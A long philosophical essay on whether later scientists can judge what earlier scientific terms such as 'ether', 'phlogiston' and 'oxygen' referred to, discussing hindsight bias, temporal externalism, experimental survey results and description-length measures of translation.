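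Stanford's remaining example is Lavoisier, who found it difficult to conceive how heat could make bodies expand unless a real, very subtle fluid got in between their particles and pushed them apart. Physicists now explain expansion by the motion of the particles themselves. Hardly anyone thinks that "caloric", the name for this fluid, referred to anything, whereas Psillos thinks that "ether" did. So scientists have misjudged what was essential both where a case can be made that the term referred and where few would make one.

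Stanford can accept that all of these words referred, and for the sake of argument he grants Psillos that "ether" did. He argues that leading scientists thought carefully about which features of the things they posited were indispensable and, judged by current theories, got it wrong. We may be no better at picking out the indispensable features of electrons or genes. Psillos admits that finding the core of an old description takes some rational reconstruction. But nobody can yet reconstruct our own theories in that way, because nobody has seen what will replace them.

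This is good evidence against relying on the people who hold a theory to say which parts of it are essential, but weaker evidence that nobody could have done better. In 1891 Hans Driesch separated the two cells of early sea urchin embryos and saw single cells grow into complete, though small, larvae. His result did not settle the matter, but it gave Weismann's contemporaries a reason to doubt that the first division gives each cell a different portion of the hereditary material.

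Scientists have also erred in the other direction. *Criteria for Attributing Predictive Responsibility in the Scientific Realism Debate* (Lyons, 2009) quotes the chemist Alexander Smith, who wrote in 1910 that the atomic hypothesis was a convenient form of speech and fell far short of proving that atoms exist. Smith thought he could do without a claim that chemists now take to be literally true.

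### Why the successes always seem to come from the true parts

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford generalized the complaint about hindsight. Realists such as Kitcher and Psillos say that discarded theories succeeded because of their true parts. To check this, a historian needs two lists for each theory, one of the parts that were true and one of the parts that produced its successes. It would be impressive if the lists matched in case after case and had been drawn up independently, but the historian uses present science to draw up both. We use electromagnetic theory, our present account of how light behaves, to decide both which of Fresnel's claims about light were true and which he needed for his predictions. The lists are then almost bound to match, whatever the history was like.

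An investor could do the same with a profitable year by crediting the profits to the hunches that turned out right, then reporting that every hunch behind the profits was right.

The argument also applies to reference. An interpreter uses electromagnetic theory to decide both what "ether" could have referred to and which parts of the old description mattered, so it is no surprise that the electromagnetic field fits those parts.

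Lyons thinks Stanford was unfair to Psillos, who had stated a test that does not need hindsight. According to the test, a hypothesis is essential to a prediction if it meets three conditions:

1. Together with the theory's other hypotheses and some background assumptions, it yields the prediction.
2. Those other hypotheses and assumptions do not yield the prediction without it.
3. No other available hypothesis could replace it. A replacement would have to be consistent with the rest, yield the same prediction, have some explanatory potential, and not be made up for the purpose.

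None of these conditions mentions truth or a later theory. If "available" means available when scientists made the prediction, a contemporary could in principle have checked all three.

Lyons examined Psillos's case studies and found that Psillos never applies the test. For the ether, Psillos shows that physicists kept the Lagrangian dynamics of light, a general method for calculating how a system moves without saying what it is made of, and abandoned the mechanical models. He then treats the dynamics as essential and the models as inessential because only the dynamics survived, which is exactly what Stanford objected to.

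Lyons doubts that anyone could apply the test. Psillos does not say when an alternative counts as available, or how much it must be able to explain. The third condition also has little to do with what produced the prediction. If a rival chemist thinks of a replacement, a hypothesis that was essential no longer is, even though its place in the calculation has not changed.

### Votsis on what the calculation uses

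In *The Prospective Stance in Realism*, Votsis (2011) agrees with Stanford that scientists' opinions are a poor guide to what is essential. He thinks realists went wrong by relying on those opinions and by treating survival as the mark of truth, and he proposes looking at the derivations instead. He argues that only the mathematical parts of a theory always take part in producing its confirmed predictions. An equation predicts nothing until its symbols mean something, so he looks for its minimal interpretation, which is the least one has to assume to derive the prediction from it. This depends only on what follows from what, so people can work it out while the theory is still in use.

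His main historical example is Fresnel's equations for reflection, which give the share of light that a surface reflects at each angle. The inputs are the angle and the refractive indexes of the two materials, which measure how much each slows light down. When light in air falls straight onto glass with an index of 1.5, the reflected share is the square of (1.5 − 1)/(1.5 + 1), or 4 per cent. This calculation does not require a mechanical medium, and physicists later derived the same equations from electromagnetic theory, without the ether.

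Votsis grants that Fresnel and his contemporaries seem not to have noticed that the ether was idle, and that people arguably worked this out only in retrospect, but he does not think it matters. A proof can contain an unnecessary premise before anyone notices it, and in the same way the equations implied the predictions without the ether, whether or not Fresnel knew it. That is correct, but it answers only part of the objection. Stanford also wanted to know whether we can find the idle parts of our own theories before we have their successors to guide us.

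It also matters where the derivation begins. Fresnel reasoned about the ether to get his equations, but if the derivation starts from those equations, the ether plays no part in it. Rivat points out that scientists may realise only later, perhaps because of a new theory, that they could have skipped the first step of a derivation and started from more modest assumptions.

Equations can also survive without describing much. Stanford's example is Francis Galton's law of ancestral inheritance, the most predictively successful part of his theory of heredity. Under the law, the parents together contribute half of a person's hereditary material, the grandparents a quarter, the great-grandparents an eighth, and so on. Modern genetics gives the same averages for a freely breeding population, but geneticists don't think that grandparents contribute anything except through the parents, so Galton's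 fractions no longer describe how inheritance works.

Votsis could reply that Galton's predictions needed only the averages, so the direct contributions from remote ancestors were never part of the minimal interpretation. This is a fair reply, but it saves hardly more than the predictions. Fresnel's equations leave a realist with more, because using them requires assuming that light has a definite speed in glass, which nobody can see.

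Votsis also predicts that any more successful successor to quantum mechanics will contain the Schrödinger equation, at least as a limiting case, and that the equation's symbols will keep much of their practical meaning. The equation describes how a quantum system changes over time. It predicts that particles sometimes get through barriers they lack the energy to climb, an effect that flash memory depends on. Votsis does not extend his prediction to the competing accounts of what the equation implies about reality, such as the many-worlds interpretation. These accounts have so far added nothing to the theory's confirmed predictions, so he thinks realists can do without them until there is evidence to choose between them.

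That involves no hindsight, since nobody knows what the successor will be. But the forecast is not very risky. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who thinks science aims only to get observable things right, points out that scientists won't accept a new theory unless it makes roughly the same predictions as the old one where the old one had been confirmed. A theory that met this demand would probably yield something like the Schrödinger equation whether or not the equation described anything unobservable. Votsis answers that van Fraassen has explained why successful equations survive but not why they succeeded. He may be right, but then the equation's survival would not be what supports realism.

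Chang raised the related worry that parts of a theory may survive because people can't think any other way or simply want to keep them. Votsis replies that scientists have given up centuries-old convictions, including determinism and the belief that heat is a substance, when better predictions required it. This is a good reason to think that conservatism doesn't explain everything that survives.

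As a test of reference, though, Votsis's proposal is incomplete. On his proposal, the success of Fresnel's equations is no evidence that "ether" referred, but this doesn't show that the word failed to refer. The proposal also leaves open how much of the description of an electron someone has to get right to be talking about electrons.

### Rivat on the range where a theory works

Rivat's proposal is a test of reference. He keeps Psillos's combination of a cause and a description, and adds a restriction to both. Every theory has a range of conditions, such as distances, speeds or energies, over which its predictions are accurate. On his account, a term refers to a thing if three conditions hold:

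1. People use the term to pick out the cause of some observed phenomena, and that cause is something they can specify within the theory's accurate range.
2. The thing fits the core causal description that the theory associates with the term.
3. That description is about the thing as it is within the accurate range.

Ernest Rutherford's discovery of the atomic nucleus is an example. Around 1910 he and his colleagues fired positively charged particles at thin metal foils, and a few bounced back. Rutherford inferred that each atom has a very small, massive, charged centre. He could calculate an upper limit on the centre's size from the energy of the particles, but he could not tell what was inside it. On Rivat's account, "nucleus" therefore referred to the whole compact centre, not to individual neutrons, although a collection of protons and neutrons also fits Rutherford's rough description.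 Some calculations treated the nucleus as a point, but no experiment had reached distances short enough to test that assumption, so it played no part in fixing what the word referred to. A physicist could have said all this in 1911 from the energies of the particles alone.

Rivat's most detailed example is free fall. According to Galileo's law, every body near the ground falls with the same constant acceleration, *g*. Suppose that experimenters suspect the law fails at great heights but have no better theory. Rivat would have them add correction terms for whatever they don't know:

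acceleration = *g* × [1 + *a*₁(*z*/*z*₀) + *a*₂(*z*/*z*₀)² + …]

Here *z* is the height, and *z*₀ is the cut-off scale, roughly the height at which the law breaks down. The coefficients *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on can be determined only by experiment. When *z* is much smaller than *z*₀, the corrections are tiny and each is much smaller than the one before, whatever the underlying physics turns out to be.

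The experimenters can estimate *z*₀ without knowing that the Earth attracts things. Say they find that bodies 5 km up fall with an acceleration 0.157 per cent smaller than at the ground. If they ignore all but the first correction and guess that *a*₁ is about 1 in size, then *z*/*z*₀ is 0.00157 and *z*₀ is about 3,200 km. Newton's theory later gives the exact answer. The acceleration is inversely proportional to the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, so *z*₀ is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 km, with *a*₁ = −2 and *a*₂ = 3. The experimenters' estimate was too small by a factor of two.

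At a height of 100 metres, the first correction is about 3 parts in 100,000. At a height of one Earth radius, the successive corrections are −2, 3, −4 and so on. They grow in size, so the formula is useless there. Bodies at that height still fall, however, with a quarter of the acceleration at the ground.

Rivat concludes that Galileo's "heaviness" can refer only to something specifiable at heights well below *z*₀. It could therefore refer to a large-scale property of the body, but not to a force between the body and the Earth, since Galileo's law describes only the falling body. Rivat suggests that in this narrow domain one can reinterpret Newton's force per unit of mass as such a property, though he admits that many details are missing. He also has reason to expect the word to keep its referent, because the correction terms can absorb the effects of almost any new theory and are negligible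 close to the ground. What Galileo said about falling bodies there therefore hardly depends on which new theory is true.

### Could anyone have found the limits in advance?

Newton's law of gravitation has a limit of the same kind at short distances. It makes the attraction infinite at zero distance, which is a reason to suspect the law even without a rival theory. Here the corrections depend on *r*₀/*r*, where *r* is the distance from the attracting body's centre. According to general relativity, *r*₀ is the radius to which one would have to squeeze the body to make it a black hole. For the Earth this is about 9 millimetres, so *r*₀/*r* at the Earth's surface is roughly a billionth.

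Nineteenth-century astronomers had the data to estimate *r*₀ for the Sun. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc a century more than Newton's law predicts. If we attribute this excess entirely to the first correction and set its coefficient at 1, *r*₀ comes out at about 9 km, compared with the true figure of 3 km.

But nobody at the time could be sure that the discrepancy marked a limit of Newton's law. Leverrier, who discovered it, sensibly proposed an unseen planet near the Sun, since he had explained the odd motion of Uranus in the same way and Neptune was found there. An astronomer who had applied Rivat's method to Uranus before 1846 would have inferred that Newton's law breaks down at large distances, when the real cause was another planet. The method can use a failed prediction to estimate where a theory fails only if the theory caused the failure.

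Hao makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that scientists can usually specify where a theory is accurate only once they have its successor. Physicists, for example, properly understood the limits of Newtonian mechanics only after they had relativity. Rivat could reply that his rule doesn't require this knowledge, because it lets people use the range they have already tested and withhold judgement about the rest. This seems right, and it is why the nucleus example is convincing.

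Rivat's technique also relies on the theory of such corrections, known as effective theory, which physicists developed in the twentieth century. Rivat rewrites both laws of free fall in modern notation before applying the technique. Nobody in 1638 could have followed this procedure, but its recent origin doesn't prevent us from using it on current physics, much of which physicists already regard as effective theory.

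### His verdicts on ether and phlogiston

Rivat's rule gives him a further reason to deny that "luminiferous ether" referred. Maxwell and his followers believed that the ether's fine particles passed light along by acting on one another mechanically, a claim about distances far smaller than any experiment of the time could reach. The patterns that light makes when it passes through slits or round obstacles were strong evidence that it behaves like a wave over larger distances, whatever the medium was made of. Rivat concludes that physicists could speak reliably about light waves, but had no good reason even then to think that "ether" referred.

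This verdict depends on including the particles in the core description. Without them, "ether" means something like "whatever carries light waves over the distances we can test", and it might well pass. Rivat objects that such a thin description could fit very different things, including a background spacetime containing photons. But he also says that his rule takes the core description as given. Stanford's original problem therefore remains, because whether an untested belief drops out harmlessly, as the point-like nucleus did, or prevents the word from referring, as the ether's particles did, depends on whether it belongs to the core.

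One could reach a verdict without hindsight by asking what the scientists insisted on. Maxwell insisted on a material medium, so by this test "ether" did not refer to anything real. Newton publicly declined to say what causes gravity, so an interpreter can leave the mechanism out of his description, as Rivat does, and count "gravity" as referring to something real. But Weismann insisted that each cell receives a different portion of the hereditary material, so the same test implies that he was not talking about anything real, which few biologists would accept. If we excuse Weismann because his microscope could not have shown him the portions, we should excuse Maxwell too.

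For phlogiston, the relevant range covers substances, weights and volumes. Rivat thinks the chemists had clear evidence that something is exchanged when things burn. They could have referred to it as a "principle of combustion" if they had left open whether it goes in or comes out. But they said it comes out, and they lacked the experiments to establish this. Many explained why metals gain weight when they turn to calx by supposing that phlogiston is lighter than air, which they could not test independently. Lavoisier and his allies later got better evidence about the exchange by weighing what went into and came out of closed vessels.

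A cautious chemist in 1770 could have suspended judgement on these grounds, since the gain in weight was already known. But a less cautious one, watching a log burn to ash, would have said that the evidence for something coming out was excellent. Rivat concedes that the range here is much more indefinite than in physics. Without a number like *z*₀, it is hard to show that the direction of the exchange lay outside the theory's range without relying on our knowledge that the chemists got it wrong.

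### The choice of examples

Even a rule that needs no hindsight can look better than it is if someone chooses the examples with hindsight. Mizrahi's *Historical Inductions* makes this complaint against critics of realism. Laudan listed twelve successful theories that scientists later rejected, the philosopher Peter Vickers listed twenty, and Stanford's 2006 book has eight theory changes whose later stages nobody had thought of beforehand. None of these is a random sample. Mizrahi thinks a few successful but false theories can't show that success is a poor sign of truth, just as a few smokers who never got lung cancer can't show that smoking is safe.

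Stanford's three quotations have the same weakness. He chose Maxwell, Weismann and Lavoisier because they were wrong. To find out how often scientists misjudge what is essential, we would also have to count the times they insisted a feature was essential and later scientists kept it, as happened with Rutherford's small, massive centre. Nobody seems to have done this. Stanford's cases still show that confidence and expertise don't prevent the mistake, which is all he needs against a realist who relies on scientists' judgement.

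The defenders chose their examples with hindsight too. Philosophers were citing Fresnel's equations as a case of survival long before Votsis used them. Rivat works through two laws of gravity whose limits physicists now know exactly, and he calls the ether and phlogiston the "usual suspects". He admits that his account may fail elsewhere. Of all these verdicts, only Votsis's forecasts about quantum theory were made before anyone could know the answer, and nobody can check them until physicists find a successor to that theory.

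## Can later usage settle what earlier speakers meant?

Defenders of retrospective verdicts can reply that hindsight is simply knowledge, not a source of bias. Suppose a man bought a ring in 1700 that the seller described as gold, and a chemist who tests it today finds brass. The chemist can call the seller's description false without forcing modern beliefs on anybody, because the buyer wanted gold, not whatever a jeweller in 1700 would have accepted as gold, and would have welcomed a better test. If earlier speakers used their words for whatever substance their samples were made of, as the causal theory of reference holds, then people who know more about nature are better judges of what those words referred to.

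Deferring to later speakers can be reasonable. In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, Jackman (2005) imagines hearing from a zoologist that people will soon stop calling sloths mammals, because sloths have turned out to be cold-blooded and to lay eggs. He would conclude that he was already wrong about sloths. Other changes in usage give no reason to defer. "Zipper" began as a brand name and came to mean any fastener of that kind because the brand sold so well, but people who had used it only for the brand had made no mistake. Jackman thinks we should defer only when later speakers changed their usage because they had learned something or removed an inconsistency.

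This is a good defence of the verdict on the ring, but it helps less with the disputed words. Chemists can know what was in Priestley's jar without knowing whether he was naming a gas or a variety of air. In Newton's case, better knowledge created the problem, because nobody could ask which of two quantities he meant by "mass" until physicists had distinguished them.

### Letting later speakers decide

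Temporal externalism offers a bolder defence. On this view, what a word means now depends partly on how people use it later, so later speakers can help settle what earlier speakers meant as well as discover it. This gives them a little of the authority parents have when they name a child. Parents can't be biased about what the name is, because their choice makes it the child's name.

The original version comes from Jackman's *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (1999), which uses the name "Grant's zebra" as one of its main examples. According to Jackman, naturalists first gave this name to a type of zebra from Kenya, and a few years later called a different-looking type from what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They later discovered that the two types interbreed near the Zambezi river and shade into each other, and they kept the names for two races of one species. Jackman thinks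 that if they had explored the Zambezi before Zimbabwe, they would probably have concluded that Grant's zebra lives across most of East Africa and changes gradually towards the south. The name would then have covered the whole species.

The Kenyan zebras have striped feet and those in Zimbabwe do not. Jackman therefore holds that an early naturalist who said "Grant's zebra has striped feet" said something true, given how people went on to use the name, but that the same words would have been false if the explorers had taken the other route. If the naturalist had said only that Grant's zebra has stripes, he would have been right either way.

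Jackman argues mainly from consistency. Many philosophers accept that what people mean can depend on how earlier speakers used a name, or on how experts in their community use a word. Jackman thinks it arbitrary to count past and present speakers but leave out future ones, since a linguistic practice doesn't end with its present speakers. He doesn't think this requires backward causation. Someone can buy the winning lottery ticket five days before the draw, even though the draw has no causal effect on the purchase.

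The lottery example answers the worry about causes. But the buyer had entered a lottery, whose rules let a later draw determine which ticket wins. The temporal externalist still has to show that speakers had entered a comparable arrangement that let later speakers determine what the earlier speakers' words pick out.

Jackman limits which later usages can settle what earlier speakers meant. When people's beliefs about a word turn out to conflict, they can usually restore consistency in several ways. He counts a later usage only if it keeps enough of the earlier speakers' firmest beliefs and applications, and no alternative keeps significantly more. He calls such an outcome an "accessible" equilibrium. The present use of "girl" was not accessible from its older use, which covered boys as well, so people who called a boy a girl were not mistaken. He suggests that by 1750 "gold" may have had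 only one accessible outcome left, in which case nothing that happened later could affect what it meant.

### Letting later scientists choose the core

Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, combine temporal externalism with Psillos's theory of core causal descriptions. That theory has trouble with Lavoisier's "oxygen", which referred to nothing if his false belief about acids belongs to the core. Iikawa and Sasaki avoid this by taking the core from a later theory. In outline, an old term refers to a thing under these conditions:

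1. The earlier speakers and the later theory share some descriptions, such as how to produce the gas.
2. The later theory's core causal description explains why the shared descriptions are true.
3. The thing, and nothing else, fits that core description.

Lavoisier's "oxygen" passes the test, and his mistake about acids no longer matters, because chemists still accept his way of producing the gas and can explain why it works by what oxygen is made of.

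They think this also improves on partial denotation. If someone in the sixteenth century had pointed at platinum and called it gold, Iikawa and Sasaki would say the remark was false, while a theorist who thinks "gold" then partially denoted both metals has to say it was neither true nor false. But "neither" might be the right answer if nothing about the speakers of the time excluded platinum. The example supports the theory only for people who already have the intuition that the remark was false.

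Stanford complained that realists choose the core partly by looking at current theories. Iikawa and Sasaki make this part of their theory by letting later scientists decide what the core is. As a result, whether an old word referred can depend on whether anyone kept it. Suppose chemists had kept "phlogiston" as their name for electrons. They would have agreed with the phlogiston chemists that metals lose phlogiston when they rust, and their theory of electrons would have explained why. Stahl would then have met Iikawa and Sasaki's conditions for referring to electrons. Chang suspected people of judging old words by whether scientists had kept them, and Iikawa and Sasaki come close to recommending this.

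The theory also gives present-day scientists less authority over past meanings than it first seems to. Iikawa and Sasaki accept that reference is always provisional, because scientists will keep revising their theories. Today's chemists are therefore only the latest to judge what Lavoisier was referring to, and later chemists may revise that judgment.

### The islanders and the aeroplane

Much of this debate goes back to a thought experiment in Mark Wilson's *Predicate Meets Property* (1982). In Reinikainen's retelling (*Meaning in time*, 2022), a people called the Druids live on an island where every bird can fly and nothing else does. When an aeroplane passes overhead, they call it a "great silver bird". In another version, the aeroplane crashes in a remote part of the island and the Druids find it some months later. They call it a "great silver house" and learn only later that some houses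 fly.

Jackman's version, which gives the islanders' word as "ave", adds what they think about their own usage. Those who first saw the aeroplane in the air conclude that not all aves are alive, while those who first saw it on the ground conclude that aves are not the only things that fly. Each group believes it still uses "ave" as it always did and has merely learned something new about the world.

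Jackman takes the story to show that later usage decides. On his view, "ave" meant "flying thing" all along in the first history and "bird" all along in the second, so both groups are right about their own past. Wilson himself, however, held that evidence about what a word applies to should come from reasonable extrapolation from the speakers' practice at the time, and he suggested treating the early word much as Field treats "mass". On that reading, "All aves lay eggs" was neither true nor false, since it is true if "ave" means "bird" but false if it means "flying thing".

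Jackman admits that there may be no conclusive reason to prefer his reading to this one. He thinks his own preserves more continuity and suits people who already accept that a community's past and present usage affects what its members mean. Reinikainen sympathizes with Wilson.

The story more firmly supports the conclusion that the islanders can be sure they have kept a word's meaning and be wrong. Their lives are the same in both versions until the aeroplane arrives, so if what they meant depended only on their lives up to then, "ave" had the same meaning in both. Afterwards one group applies the word to aeroplanes and the other refuses to. Both are sure they have kept the old meaning, but at least one has changed or sharpened it without noticing.

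A temporal externalist can avoid this conclusion by saying that the early meanings differed. Even then, the feeling of continuity can't be independent evidence for the verdict, because the same later events produced both the feeling and the meaning it is supposed to confirm. This weakens Putnam's appeal to Bohr's continued use of "electron", since the islanders would have gone on using "ave" without explanation however they first encountered the aeroplane.

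### Forty years on Twin Earth

In *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference* (2021), Koch and Wiegmann tested whether ordinary speakers think a word's referent can change without anyone intending it to. They ran two online experiments, each with 200 native English speakers. Participants first had to pass a short exercise on the difference between a statement being true and the speaker having good reason to believe it, and about three quarters did.

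In the first experiment, participants read about a group of people who arrive on Twin Earth in 1750, when nobody knows the chemical composition of water. One of them, Mary, points at a pond of XYZ and says that there is water in it. Participants judged whether this was true, then read one of two randomly assigned continuations. In one, the group settles down and spends forty years drinking the liquid, washing in it and calling it "water". In the other, everyone falls asleep for forty years. In both versions, Mary then points at the same pond and repeats her remark, and participants judged it again. The second experiment used "salt" and a white crystalline substance in a cave.

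| | Called the remark true on arrival | Called it true forty years later | Switched from false to true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Water", group used the word | 16% | 40% | 32% |
| "Water", group slept | 13% | 11% | 2% |
| "Salt", group used the word | 19% | 53% | 47% |
| "Salt", group slept | 12% | 16% | 9% |

The settlers in the story believe throughout that the liquid is water, and none of them means to use the word in a new way. Yet a third to a half of the participants judged that the same remark had gone from false to true. In a follow-up with the "salt" story, Koch and Wiegmann asked people who had called both remarks false whether the remark would eventually become true if the settlers stayed much longer, and 28 per cent said yes. Evidently, many ordinary speakers don't think a word must keep its referent just because the community believes it is using the word as before.

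However, the results depend a good deal on which question was asked. About half the participants said that when the settlers arrived, their word referred to XYZ or to both substances, but far fewer called the remark true. Koch and Wiegmann suspect that some of them took the question about reference to be about what the speaker had in mind, since the training exercise had covered truth but not reference.

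These experiments test whether forty years of use can change what a word means by the end of that time. They don't test temporal externalism, the stronger view that later use can affect what the word meant at the beginning. Participants also judged the first remark before they knew what the settlers would later do. To test temporal externalism, researchers would have to tell participants about the later usage and then ask whether Mary had spoken truly in 1750.

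### Could the later judges be wrong?

The philosopher Jessica Brown objected that we do not defer to future usage. Suppose linguists had told the early naturalists, on good evidence, that "Grant's zebra" would one day cover several different-looking zebras. Brown thinks the naturalists would have expected the name to change its meaning, and would not have begun to doubt that Grant's zebra has striped feet. Jackman replies that linguists predict changes like the one in "zipper", which nobody needs to defer to. He thinks the naturalists would probably have accepted the correction if they had heard about the interbreeding instead.

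But zoologists discover the interbreeding in both of Jackman's histories. They end up knowing the same facts about the animals, and differ over the name only because they explored in a different order. An early naturalist could sensibly defer to them about where the zebras live and which ones breed together, but that wouldn't settle whether the name covered the zebras in Zimbabwe. Jackman grants that each outcome is reasonable and says it is enough that the one people adopted was an improvement. That gives them a reason to use the name in the new way from then on, but it doesn't show that the early naturalist already meant it that way. Temporal externalism therefore can't justify deferring to later speakers by comparing them to the chemist who tested the ring, because she knew something relevant that the seller didn't.

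Reinikainen raises the more general difficulty that later speakers can settle what earlier ones meant only if they can also try and fail, since otherwise whatever they say is right simply because they say it. Iikawa and Sasaki answer that later scientists can fail in two ways. The core description they supply may be false, or fit more than one kind of thing. They may also be wrong about which descriptions the earlier speakers accepted. If Lavoisier had really performed a different experiment that could not isolate oxygen, modern chemists would be wrong to read their "oxygen" into his account of it.

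This answers Reinikainen on mistakes about nature and about old documents. But later scientists can still choose which of the shared descriptions matter and what counts as the core, and the disputes over the ether and phlogiston are about those choices. Jackman (2020), in *Construction and continuity*, reports Sarah Sawyer's related objection that temporal externalism does not leave enough room for a whole community to be wrong.

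The view also makes whoever prevails right about what the losers meant. Imagine that the Druids live in two villages, and that one first sees an aeroplane in the air while the other first finds one on the ground. Jackman holds that when a community splits in this way, neither side is entitled to say what their common ancestors meant. But if a storm had destroyed the second village a week before the aeroplanes came, the first would have been entitled to say that their grandparents meant "flying thing". The storm would only have removed the people who might have disagreed, without giving the survivors any new knowledge of their grandparents.

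Something similar can happen in a single conversation. Reinikainen uses an example of Wittgenstein's, in which someone asks a friend to teach the children a game, finds them playing dice, and protests that she didn't mean that sort of game. She may never have considered dice. Reinikainen suggests that she may be inventing a past in which she had ruled dice out all along. We can explain everything the two of them do by saying that her request was vague and that they later agreed how to take it, without supposing that her past meaning changed.

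Later scientists can also say they are continuing an earlier inquiry without claiming to have settled what its words meant. McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, discuss proposals to give existing words new meanings. They recommend judging whether such a proposal keeps to the same topic by what matters to the inquirers in the context, including whether they can still communicate smoothly. In this spirit, a chemist might say that Lavoisier was working on the same topic as chemists today. That could be sensible in a textbook, but it is partly a remark about what is useful to modern chemists.

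One way to limit the power of later speakers is to ask whether the earlier ones had agreed to it. Roughly, Haukioja (2019) holds in *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* that temporal externalism is true of a person's word if that person was disposed to re-evaluate earlier uses of it on learning how the community would come to use it. This disposition supplies the arrangement that the comparison with the lottery called for, and it can make temporal externalism true of some words and false of others. But it is hard to find out what speakers' dispositions were. Reinikainen points out that if a visitor from the future told John Locke how people would come to use "gold", the visit might create a disposition that Locke did not have before.

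## Do later judges favour simple translations that suit their own theory?

If later usage doesn't automatically settle what earlier speakers meant, later judges can be wrong about it, and their mistakes may be biased in one direction. Chang suspects people of siding with whoever won, and Stanford suspects realists of choosing the core of an old description with current theories in mind. More generally, people who accept a new theory may prefer verdicts that are simple to state and make the theory look good.

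Later judges might have any of several preferences. A judge who prefers continuity finds modern referents for old words, so that science looks like a steady accumulation of knowledge about the same things. A judge who prefers elimination finds that old words referred to nothing, so that the new theory looks like a decisive break with error. A judge who prefers brevity chooses the shortest translation, usually from one old term to one new term or to nothing, for reasons unrelated to anyone's reputation.

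Continuity and elimination lead to opposite verdicts on the same word, but either verdict can flatter the new theory. A critic can say that judges who decide Lavoisier's "oxygen" referred wanted a distinguished ancestor, and that judges who decide "phlogiston" did not refer wanted to be rid of a rival. A critic who can pick the motive after hearing the verdict can never be proved wrong, and so hasn't explained anything. The charge becomes testable only if the critic says beforehand which verdict on which word would flatter the new theory. One such prediction, which could easily turn out false, is that judges will be more generous to the new theory's founders than to their opponents when both made equally serious mistakes.

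### What a translation costs

Brevity is easier to measure because we can count bits. We score a translation by its description length in a stated vocabulary plus the bits needed to record where it doesn't fit, and a lower score is better.

Suppose a modern vocabulary has 1,024 basic terms, so that specifying one takes 10 bits, and Priestley left exactly 100 sentences containing "dephlogisticated air". (These numbers are invented.) Translating the phrase as "oxygen" takes 10 bits, plus another 17 for each sentence that "oxygen" doesn't fit, with 7 to identify the sentence and 10 to specify a term that does fit. A more careful rule, which translates the phrase differently in different contexts and fits every sentence, might take six terms to state, or 60 bits. "Oxygen" is the better translation if there are two misfits, since it then takes 44 bits in total, but the careful rule is better if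 there are five, since "oxygen" then takes 95.

A judge who chooses "oxygen" when there are two misfits is therefore not biased, even if the choice is convenient. A biased judge would give the misfits too little weight. For example, a judge who counted only half the bits for each misfit would put "oxygen" at 52.5 bits in the case with five misfits, and would still choose it over the careful rule. So the exact hypothesis is that later judges choose translations that are short in the successor theory's vocabulary even when a longer translation would take fewer bits in total, once misfits are counted in full.

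Which sentences count as misfits depends on the maxim of interpretation. A simple rule of charity suggests counting every sentence that comes out false. Translating "phlogiston" as referring to nothing then incurs a very large penalty, because nearly everything Stahl said about it becomes a misfit. Under Grandy's principle of humanity, a false sentence fits well enough if we can see why someone in Stahl's position would have believed it. The total penalty for the same translation is then hardly more than the 10 bits needed to state it.

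### How the choice of vocabulary can reverse the ranking

Description length also depends on the vocabulary. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), something is simple only relative to a particular measure of description length, just as something is highly probable only relative to a particular probability distribution.

The standard illustration is a riddle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives a version in which someone suggests that all emeralds are green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. This fits every emerald anyone has seen, but it seems needlessly complicated. Goodman replied that it seems complicated only in our language. If "grue" means green before that date and blue from then on, and "bleen" means the reverse, the odd hypothesis becomes that all emeralds are grue, and the ordinary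 one becomes that they are grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards.

The riddle applies to translation. Everything that English speakers called "green" in 1800 was also grue at the time, so both translations fit all their recorded uses. In our vocabulary "green" takes 10 bits and the definition of "grue" about 60. For somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, the lengths are reversed, and a preference for the shorter translation would lead them to conclude that people in 1800 meant grue. Newton's "mass" is a less fanciful example from physics. Today's physicists use the single word for rest mass and need a formula for relativistic mass, whereas many of their predecessors used the single word for relativistic mass.

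Mathematicians have a theorem that limits how much the choice of language can matter. They define the complexity of a string of symbols as the length of the shortest program that generates it. Programs in one language may be shorter than in another, but for any two general-purpose languages there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

|*K*₁(*x*) − *K*₂(*x*)| ≤ *c*

Here *K*₁(*x*) and *K*₂(*x*) are the complexities of *x* in the two languages. The constant is roughly the length of a program that converts one language into the other, and it doesn't grow with *x*. If *x* is a million bits long, a constant of a few hundred bits hardly matters. But the translation of a single word is short. A two-entry dictionary of about 120 bits could convert between English and Goodman's language, and the two translations of "green" differ by only 50 bits, so the theorem allows their ranking to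 reverse.

Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal*, note that many languages are optimal up to such a constant and ask which we should use. Nobody has a neutral answer. Müller (2006), in *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible*, tried to find one by giving less weight to "unnatural" computers, which should be hard for other computers to imitate, but concluded that it was impossible.

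One reply is that the starting language stops mattering as evidence accumulates. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses this reply for a formal method of prediction that gives simpler hypotheses a higher initial probability. With this method, people who measure simplicity differently will come to agree, given enough data. The paper argues that this reply is in tension with the usual reply to the problem that nobody can compute the method exactly and everyone has to approximate it. Historians have a more basic difficulty, because Priestley will write nothing more and future observations of emeralds won't add to what people said about them in 1800.

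The hypothesis still has content even though critics can choose the vocabulary. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* distinguishes the length of the shortest description of one hypothesis from the number of bits needed to specify an arbitrary member of a whole class. No vocabulary can make every translation short, although a suitable one can shorten any single translation. If ten old terms have 1,024 candidate referents each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible translations of the set, and fewer than one in a thousand can have a description shorter than 90 bits in any given language. So critics who fix the vocabulary before looking at the verdicts are making a claim that could turn out to be false.

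### Scoring the familiar verdicts

The table scores verdicts from the cases already discussed. "For" means that someone with that preference would tend to reach the verdict.

| Verdict | Continuity | Elimination | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr's "electron" referred to electrons | For | Against | For |
| Lavoisier's "oxygen" referred to oxygen | For | Against | For |
| "Phlogiston" referred to nothing | Against | For | For |
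| "Phlogiston" referred to electrons | For | Against | For |
| "Ether" referred to nothing | Against | For | For |
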